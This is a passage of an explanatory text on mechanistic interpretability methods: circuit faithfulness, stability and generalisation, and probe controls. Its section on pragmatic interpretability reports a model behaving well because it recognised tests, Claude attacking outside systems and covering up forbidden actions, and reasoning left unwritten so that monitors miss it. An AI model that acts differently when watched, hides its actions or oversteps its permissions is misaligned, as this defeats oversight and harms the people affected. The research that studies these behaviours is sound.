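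Wang and colleagues knew that faithfulness alone was not enough, because when they had removed all three name movers from the full model, the backup heads took over and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They illustrate the problem with two redundant subcircuits, much like $A$ and $B$ in the $\max$ network.

They therefore also tested completeness. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of heads in the circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model alike, so

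$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$

should be small for every $K$. There are too many sets to try them all. When the team chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads, the gap was small. When they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team had no explanation for them.

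Faithfulness can be misleading: someone who selected circuits by it would have chosen a simpler 13-head circuit over the more complete 26-head one. The smaller circuit left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and the less clear-cut duplicate and induction heads. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. But when the team removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the full model kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did.

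The last criterion was minimality, meaning that every head in the circuit should matter in at least some condition. For each of the 26 heads, the team found a set of other heads to remove so that also removing that head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference. This is a low threshold, and the backup heads mattered least.

The MLPs stayed in place throughout these tests. Removing any one of them, apart from the first, left performance good, but removing all the later ones together destroyed it. The 87% therefore measures how well the chosen heads work when the MLPs are intact. The team left the role of the MLPs for future work.

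The team also reasoned that if the model finds John by detecting a repeated name, repeating Mary should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Since the longer prompt might have caused these errors by itself, they also tried inserting sentences that mentioned John a third time instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

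Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also noticed the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the prompts they had built their account from. Later researchers have tested the circuit on prompts much further from the original templates.

### Tasks that worked less well

In 2023, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. Their paper, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, uses multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score because the answer is a single letter. The model has to determine the correct answer and then find its letter, and the team studied only how it finds the letter.

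The standard tools worked at this size, and the team identified a small set of heads and MLPs that drive the choice. They had more trouble explaining the heads that promote the correct letter. On ordinary questions, these heads seemed partly to track whether an answer came first, second, third or fourth. But B is always the second answer when the labels run from A to D, so these questions can't show whether a head tracks the letter or its place in the list. When the team used random letters as labels, their explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

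Later that year, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published *Fact Finding*, an attempt to work out how a model's MLPs store facts. They asked Pythia-2.8B to name the sport played by each of about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football.

Athletes suited the purpose well. There were only three possible sports, each a single token, so the team had many examples of every answer, whereas a question about capitals has a different answer for each country. A first name or surname alone rarely reveals the sport, so the model has to combine the parts of the name and look up the person.

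The team roughly located where the model turned a name into a sport. Early layers combined the parts of the name, a few MLP layers then added information about the sport that a linear probe could read, and later attention heads carried that information to the end of the prompt. The team could not explain how the neurons in those MLP layers did this.

The athlete task has the properties that researchers usually look for, but it is harder to study than the indirect-object task because no rule leads from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. The sentence about Mary and John contains everything needed to find the answer, and a short rule finds it in steps that the experimenter can look for. If the model has simply memorised each athlete's sport, there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to discover, however well the experimenter designs the prompts.

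### Choosing examples after seeing the results

Wang and colleagues chose one task and analysed it. Anthropic's 2025 work with attribution graphs covered many more kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including doing sums, writing rhymes and refusing harmful requests. The published examples came from the roughly one quarter of prompts for which the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight. The researchers cautioned that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

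The figure of one quarter is a rough estimate, and the researchers judged what counted as satisfying. It also depends on which prompts they tried, so it might not hold for a random sample of what people ask a chatbot.

Selecting successful cases affects some conclusions more than others. One well-tested graph is enough to show that a model can plan a rhyme ahead, but a collection of such graphs can't show how often models work in neat steps, because graphs with neat steps are easier to read and so more likely to be published. The unreadable three quarters of graphs could reflect the same kinds of mechanism, hidden by the tool's errors, or quite different ones.

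### The streetlight objection

Critics compare choosing narrow tasks to the old joke about a man who drops his keys in the dark but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of the field, Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell argued that researchers should judge interpretability partly by whether it helps with practical tasks. Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, share the concern about hand-picked tasks in their own review.

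Stephen Casper developed the objection in a series of essays in 2023. Turning a network's computation into a readable procedure is like writing a program for the same task. People can do this for modular addition, or for finding the name that appears once, because they could have written the program without looking at the network. Nobody can write a program by hand that does most of what a language model does. Even if researchers get much faster at the simple tasks, their success may therefore be little evidence that they can do the same for the rest.

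Wang and colleagues defended their study with the same comparison to biology that supporters of small networks make. They found backup heads and negative name movers only because they studied one task so closely, and their early results suggested that negative heads also operate in other tasks. Casper accepted that toy problems have led to useful theories elsewhere, but replied that the work should eventually produce tools that compete with other engineering methods. After about six years of research on circuits, Casper saw no clear trend toward such tools.

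In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism, arguing that researchers who hope for complete explanations have put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Hilton and others at the Alignment Research Center released a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model the group believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The group put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

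By this standard, the circuit in GPT-2 small is far from a complete explanation, since it leaves the MLPs mostly unexplained and fails the hardest completeness tests. Hilton's result also weakens the assumption behind the streetlight joke. If researchers can't fully explain 432 parameters, small models are harder to understand than they look. But the result does not address Casper's doubt that success on such models would help with large ones.

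### A narrow task or a small model?

If the task is narrow, researchers could train a small model on that task alone. In a 2023 online forum discussion, a researcher at Redwood Research, the organisation behind most of the work on indirect objects, argued that this should perhaps be the default. The researcher was not sure that the study of GPT-2 small was much more interesting than training a new model on similar sentences and interpreting that. The researcher had skimmed between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text like GPT-2's training data, and thought the exact task was hardly important for a model trained on such text.

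An Anthropic researcher in the same discussion also leaned towards the small model. A large model probably has many circuits superimposed on the one under study. These may be inactive on a narrow set of prompts and active on others, so an account that fits the prompts could be wrong about the components. In a small model, researchers can test the account on everything the model was trained to do. How far the findings apply to large models remains uncertain, but that uncertainty is easy to see.

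In Anthropic's early days, this researcher studied arithmetic in language models by looking only at their behaviour on arithmetic expressions. Clear patterns appeared at once, along with the beginnings of an explanation. But on ordinary text, the same components did other things, which were often their main role. The researcher called this a very casual investigation, so it is weak evidence about more careful work, but it shows how studying a narrow task can lead researchers to mislabel a component.

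Another participant asked whether induction heads had the same problem, since researchers identify them on repeated text but the heads also do other things. The Anthropic researcher partly disagreed, having looked informally at many random examples and concluded that most of these heads mainly perform induction. Repeated text is also far more common than sentences about giving someone a drink.

The Redwood researcher named one case that clearly requires studying the real model, which is when that model behaves strangely on a narrow set of inputs. Training another model on those inputs will not explain the behavior, because it probably depends on what the original model learned from a much wider range of text.

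The same reasoning applies to the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They suspected that these heads exist because training randomly switched off parts of the network, a technique called dropout, so a small model trained without dropout might not develop them. A small model trained on 15 templates might also learn a shortcut that works only for those templates. The real model is therefore better for discovering such a phenomenon. Small models are better for finding its cause, because researchers could train many of them with and without dropout and count the backup heads, which they can't do with a single copy of GPT-2 small.

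### Starting from the problem

Some large groups now start with a problem they want to solve and accept whatever task it involves. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the indirect-object circuit, co-wrote it.

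The main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well in them. Good behaviour was confounded with noticing the test, much as genre was confounded with sentiment in the film reviews.

Anthropic researchers built a steering vector from the difference between the model's activations on prompts saying it was in a test and prompts saying it was talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

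The method uses the same kind of contrast as the prompts about Mary and John, but the researchers did not need to know which heads produced the difference. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda pointed out that years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to this result.

The 8% needs careful interpretation because the model may sometimes have recognised the tests anyway. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the vector as only a partial solution. Subtracting any large vector can also disturb a model, so comparing the result with random vectors of the same size helps to determine how much of the change comes from the model's beliefs about being tested.

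The team's work on SAEs was another reason for the change. For the first half of 2024, they had mostly tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what an improvement would mean. They learned more when they tested SAEs on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a probe built from a few SAE directions would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this mostly proved false. According to Nanda, SAEs were useful for finding explanations that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

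Nanda said the team now narrows its options to problems that are likely to matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, that suit the skills of interpretability researchers, and that the team can study on existing models. The team then looks for a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would count as progress towards the real goal. If the goal is to stop future models from recognising tests, the proxy task could be suppressing that recognition in a current model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning before inventing more complicated methods.

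The team still allows open-ended exploration. For instance, members have read transcripts from the training of Google's Gemini 3 to look for odd behaviour. They aim to stop exploring after two weeks and find an objective task that tests whether they have learned anything. If they can't find one, they change their approach or drop the problem.

This way of choosing avoids part of the streetlight objection, since the problem matters whether or not it is easy. Researchers must still be able to study it on today's models, which favours problems that are easier to study, though Nanda argues that there are far more of these than there were a year earlier because the models are more capable.

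*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal. In the evaluation example, a team could make a model less likely to mention that it is being tested without changing whether it recognises a test.

A commenter on the announcement objected to the whole style of reasoning, arguing that a rule requiring a path to impact within ten years would have excluded Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. A few successful proxy tasks can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which research is most useful in the long run.

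A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic research, including on how models generalise from their training.

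This is partly because models have become harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. The team wants to detect misaligned thinking that a model does not write down.

It also investigates real incidents, including cases in which Claude attacked outside computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which details of the situation influenced it. Investigators can't pick incidents for their one-token answers or convenient contrast prompts. Nanda also considers such investigations a good use of interpretability, but he expects researchers who study real behaviour to face a "mountain of confounders".

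## Whether circuits hold beyond the chosen inputs

A circuit is useful for investigating a real incident only if it also describes the model on prompts other than those used to find it. Researchers check this by rewording the prompts, drawing a new sample or changing the search settings, and comparing the results. They also have to separate the model's normal behaviour from its reaction to the experiment.

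### When later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top-ranked next token. The total effect is how far that score falls when an experimenter replaces the layer's output with one from another prompt. The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since the replacement removes the layer's direct contribution and may also remove information that later layers use.

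The team tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. When the team ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more, which they named the hydra effect. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the preferred token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that adds 10 to the score would lower it by only about 3.

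Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so something other than dropout must be able to produce similar behaviour. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture. They ablated whole layers, so their results don't identify the heads involved.

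Some of what looks like repair may be ordinary activity. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, even when nobody intervenes. If layer 11 normally cancels part of layer 10's output, removing layer 10 leaves layer 11 with less to cancel. The total effect of the removal is then smaller than the direct effect, even though no backup part has taken over. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, where researchers found several of the best-known circuits, so those circuits are a poor guide to how much the pattern matters in other models.

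### A patch that opens an unused path

An intervention can also make part of a model look important when the model doesn't normally use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described such a case with subspace patching, which replaces only the component of an activation that lies along chosen directions.

Take a network with three internal units and the output $2h_2 + h_3$. Units $h_1$ and $h_3$ copy the input, while $h_2$ is always 0. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, because nothing reads $h_1$. Now suppose a researcher runs the network on input 0 and patches in the activations from input 1, but only along the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally:

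| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, patched | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The patch changes the output exactly as the real input would, but it never changes $h_3$. It reads the difference between the inputs from $h_1$, which doesn't affect the output, and writes half of it into $h_2$, which can affect the output but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. One test is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. Here that leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch has no effect.

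Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The arithmetic in the example still holds, and the patch there clearly misidentifies the normal route. The two groups disagree about how often this happens in language models and whether the proposed test also rejects good explanations. A successful patch along a learned direction therefore needs support from another kind of evidence, such as tracing where the model normally writes and reads the information.

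### Effects that cancel in the average

Even a correct measurement on each prompt can mislead once a researcher averages the results. Suppose that one head in a model favours whichever name came first. It adds 2 to the logit difference when that name is the right answer and subtracts 2 when it is the wrong one. Half the prompts put the right name first:

| Invented prompts | Right name first | Right name second | Average |
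|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Circuit without the head | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit minus model | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Size of the error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The head's average effect is zero, so a search based on averages would leave it out. The resulting circuit would have a faithfulness of 100%, even though it is wrong by 2 on every prompt. More prompts of the same kind would not expose the error. The two effects cancel because the order of the names is balanced, a step Wang and colleagues took to rule out a shortcut. Researchers can keep the balance and still find the head by reporting each order separately or by averaging the size of the error.

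### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations of a circuit into statistical tests. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the experimenter removes the circuit, the score of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's score.
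- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the experimenter has added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six circuits. The two from programs compiled with Tracr matched the ideal well. The other four came from trained transformers. They include the greater-than circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

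| Circuit | Where researchers found it | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Small toy transformer | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Small toy transformer | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests as long as they find no significant violation, and the team did not measure how often the tests miss real violations. The equivalence test would also pass the flawed circuit in the invented example, because that circuit beats the model on exactly half the prompts.

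The two circuits from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the full model, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. But both contained unnecessary parts, since removing about half the connections from the greater-than circuit, or about 20% from the indirect-object circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

For both GPT-2 tasks, removing only the circuit did more damage than removing every connection in the model. This happened when the team replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they set them to zero. Removing a circuit is a common test of necessity, but the damage depends partly on the replacement, so a large drop is weak evidence that the circuit contains everything relevant.

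### Harmless changes to the prompt

If a circuit identifies the indirect object in sentences about John giving Mary something, it should not depend on what he gives her. To look for exceptions, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for prompts on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, and used the replacement prompts to supply the activations for everything outside the circuit.

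In the worst case, the prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". The replacement prompt described three other people, a garden and a drink. The original test was easier, since its replacement prompts kept the same place and object. With places and objects matched, the average KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 5.15 to 0.59. But the circuit still failed badly on some prompts, giving high probability to the giver's name or to a name from the replacement prompt. The worst of these had a KL divergence more than 15 standard deviations above the average.

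Kisses and necklaces appeared in six of the ten worst cases, so the team suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The other four cases involved basketballs. All ten cases paired a prompt about a man giving something to a woman with a replacement prompt that contained only men's names, so the gender of the names could explain some of these failures. Changing the object and the names separately would test this.

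By the same measure, the greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the full model's. It had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' ideal tests, partly because it contains unnecessary connections, but these don't necessarily make its predictions less reliable.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts that repeat both Mary's name and John's. The algorithm proposed for the circuit should give no answer on these prompts. Wang and colleagues had tried such prompts only on the full model.

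| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit was unfaithful on the new prompts because it did better than the model it was supposed to explain. This happened because the test disabled everything outside the circuit. The original circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from the second "Mary", because the original prompts don't have a second "Mary". During the test, those heads could therefore detect only the repetition of "John". The circuit then suppressed "John" every time, whereas in the full model, one of the heads responsible for this suppression divided its attention between the two names.

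The circuit's heads carried over better than its connections. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the original heads, with extra connections from the added words. The connections overlapped by 92% for prompts that named Mary twice and 85% for those that named her three times.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for every indirect-object prompt that a model answered correctly. The circuits clustered by prompt format, so a single circuit averaged over all formats may not exactly match the circuit for any one of them.

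### Variation with data and settings

Searching again on slightly different data can also change the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They studied three tasks (indirect object identification, greater-than, and subject-verb agreement) in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

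They first measured exactly how much each connection in GPT-2 small mattered on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

To see how this affects whole circuits, the team used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the search on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index,

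$J = \dfrac{\text{connections in both circuits}}{\text{connections in either circuit}}$

They compared this with new datasets of the same kind and with paraphrased prompts. These are averages across models and tasks:

| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Inputs where the circuit and the model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 30% |
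| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 connections each, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 72. The rows are not strictly comparable because the team did not paraphrase the subject–verb sentences. Circuits often did badly on that task, so its absence from the paraphrasing average may partly explain why paraphrasing looks less harmful.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. But they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so neither was preferable on accuracy.

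The other two tasks provide weaker evidence. In the same model, every indirect-object circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and every subject–verb circuit on at least 73%. Because these circuits work so badly, the low overlap between them is weak evidence of how much good circuits vary.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. They caution that instability, unlike the enumeration of tiny networks, doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, because better approximations or larger samples might reduce the instability. Their measure also counts every connection equally, so it could miss a stable core of connections when the others vary between resamples.

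### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a core. They asked whether language models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target word next.

The team sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the team used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across the bands. They searched for circuits with ACDC in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran three searches per condition in each model, each with fresh prompts, and found 75 circuits in total.

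At first, the circuits seemed to be evidence of separate mechanisms. Circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The gap was small, at 0.013 to 0.032 on the Jaccard index, but statistically clear in every model. In models with more than 70 million parameters, circuits from rarer words were also larger.

But circuits with different structures can still function alike, so the team tested each circuit on the other bands. Average accuracy fell by only about two or three percentage points. In the largest model, for example, it was 88% on the circuit's own band and 86% on the others. Repeated searches within one band showed a similar pattern. Only 21 to 27% of the connections in the largest model's circuits appeared in all three searches, but each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from the other searches as on its own.

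In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Heads that record the previous token and induction heads were concentrated in the part common to all conditions, as one would expect if the models copy rare and common words in the same basic way.

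In another test, the team started with the part common to all five bands and added connections that they describe as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others. However, in all five models the increase matches the whole gap in accuracy between the common part and the full circuit, so the team seems to have added everything outside the common part, including connections that several bands share. If so, the test is weaker evidence about band-specific connections than the paper suggests. The tests of whole circuits don't have this problem.

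The average drop in those tests was small, but it depended on the direction of transfer. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rarer-band circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the smaller ones. A single mechanism could produce this pattern if it needs more of its connections for rare words, but the smaller circuits cannot fully replace the larger ones.

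The team also copied activations at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time, and matching the bands made almost no difference. These results come from the layer where copying worked best. That layer was late in the network, where the model may already have found the answer, so the results are better evidence that the model represents the answer the same way across bands than that it reaches the answer by all the same steps.

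A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results. Circuits differed in structure but transferred well, and the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Circuits from rarer words were not consistently larger this time, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of the five models. Both studies used one family of models and varied only word frequency, so they don't show that circuits for different prompt formats are interchangeable.

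### Keeping a component or keeping a connection

Part of a circuit's score can come from connections that the search did not select. Suppose an attention head sends its output to ten later components and the search keeps one of those connections. A source-level test preserves all ten because the head belongs to the circuit, whereas an edge-level test preserves only the selected one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections common to all five conditions had higher accuracy when tested at source level than at edge level, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In the largest model, a fragment that worked on only 12% of prompts at edge level looked almost complete at source level.

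Many published scores, including the 87% for the indirect-object circuit, come from tests that keep whole components. Such a score is appropriate if the claim is only about which heads matter. Researchers who draw a diagram with arrows are also making a claim about the connections, which requires an edge-level test.

### A control with a known difference

Bayat Makou and colleagues would have got the same result for rare and common words if their method always found one shared mechanism. They therefore built a positive control, a case in which they knew the mechanisms differed. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

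Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the memorised table on MLPs. The team then ran the same circuit search on those six:

| Comparison | Overlap between circuits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different search | 0.79 | 99.8–100% |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 58% |

Accuracy here means preferring the right rule's answer to the other rule's, so guessing would give 50%. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they differ this much. The control doesn't show that the method would detect a subtler difference in a large model, where two mechanisms might share many components.

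### Checks to expect from a circuit claim

The necessary checks depend on what the researchers claim:

| Claim | Checks to expect |
|---|---|
| The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour | Errors on individual inputs as well as the average, including the worst cases. A circuit that outperforms the model also counts as unfaithful. |
| These parts produce the behaviour in a normal run | Direct effects alongside ablations, removal of several parts together, and more than one kind of replacement activation. |
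| These connections matter | An edge-level score, and a comparison with random circuits of the same size. |
| The circuit explains a task | New names, objects and sentence formats that played no part in the search. |
| The search found a stable circuit | Repeated searches on resampled data and with other reasonable settings. |
| Two kinds of input use different mechanisms | Each circuit's score on the other kind of input, in both directions, and a control with a known difference. |

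Repeated searches take a lot of computation. Finding the 75 circuits for copying words took about 736 hours on graphics processors, in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. Testing a finished circuit on new prompts takes much less. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent prompts are enough to set, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on a circuit's error for 99% of prompts. That limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so testing a thousand sentences about drinks and snacks would not show whether the circuit holds for sentences about necklaces.

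## Probes and datasets that separate correlated concepts

Searching for circuits takes a lot of computation, whereas a linear probe needs only labelled examples and the activations they produce. Probes need little enough computation to run on every conversation, so researchers hope to use them to flag a model's lies or detect when it recognises a safety test. This works only if the probe detects the intended concept.

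A probe's high score can mislead in three ways, and each needs a different control. The probe may have learned the task on its own, only from which words are present. It may rely on a property that is correlated with the label, as genre was with sentiment in the film reviews. Even a probe that detects the right property may be using information that the model never uses.

### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo cannot have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised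 which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP could have memorised most of its answers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

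Random tags are an odd baseline, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for that task is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe had the lowest selectivity, the opposite of what the paper's other experiments indicated. Researchers still use selectivity, and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) relied on it to track 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*.

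A control task can't expose a confounder such as genre, because a probe that relies on genre would still look highly selective. Shuffling the labels in the film-review example has the same limitation.

### Removing what the probe found

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could read a linguistic property about equally well whether or not the model's training task had required it. To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it from BERT's activations:

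1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until probes do no better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Deleting anything from a network may damage it, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions. These are the results for the last layer, where BERT got about 94% of words right before any deletion because it could see the word it had to predict:

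| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted (of 768) | Words right after deletion | Words right after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe could detect where phrases start, but deleting that information did not harm the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use that information in an earlier layer. Parts of speech clearly mattered, but the evidence is much weaker for grammatical roles, because deleting 738 of 768 directions ruins the model whichever directions are chosen.

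Deletion also removes anything that correlates with the property. To check for this, the team gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. For parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the labels made up for the loss. For grammatical roles, accuracy reached only 73.8%, which suggests that deletion had removed other information too.

### Changing the dataset

Sharkey and colleagues' example of annotators who disagreed about directions in BERT comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). Bolukbasi's team read the ten sentences that most activated a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

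Each set looked convincing by itself. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences, though there is little reason to expect a random direction to have a meaning. Across four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within that region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share some feature, even if the direction is unrelated to that feature. They recommend checking several datasets. Some patterns held in all four, such as a steady change in how often particular words occurred.

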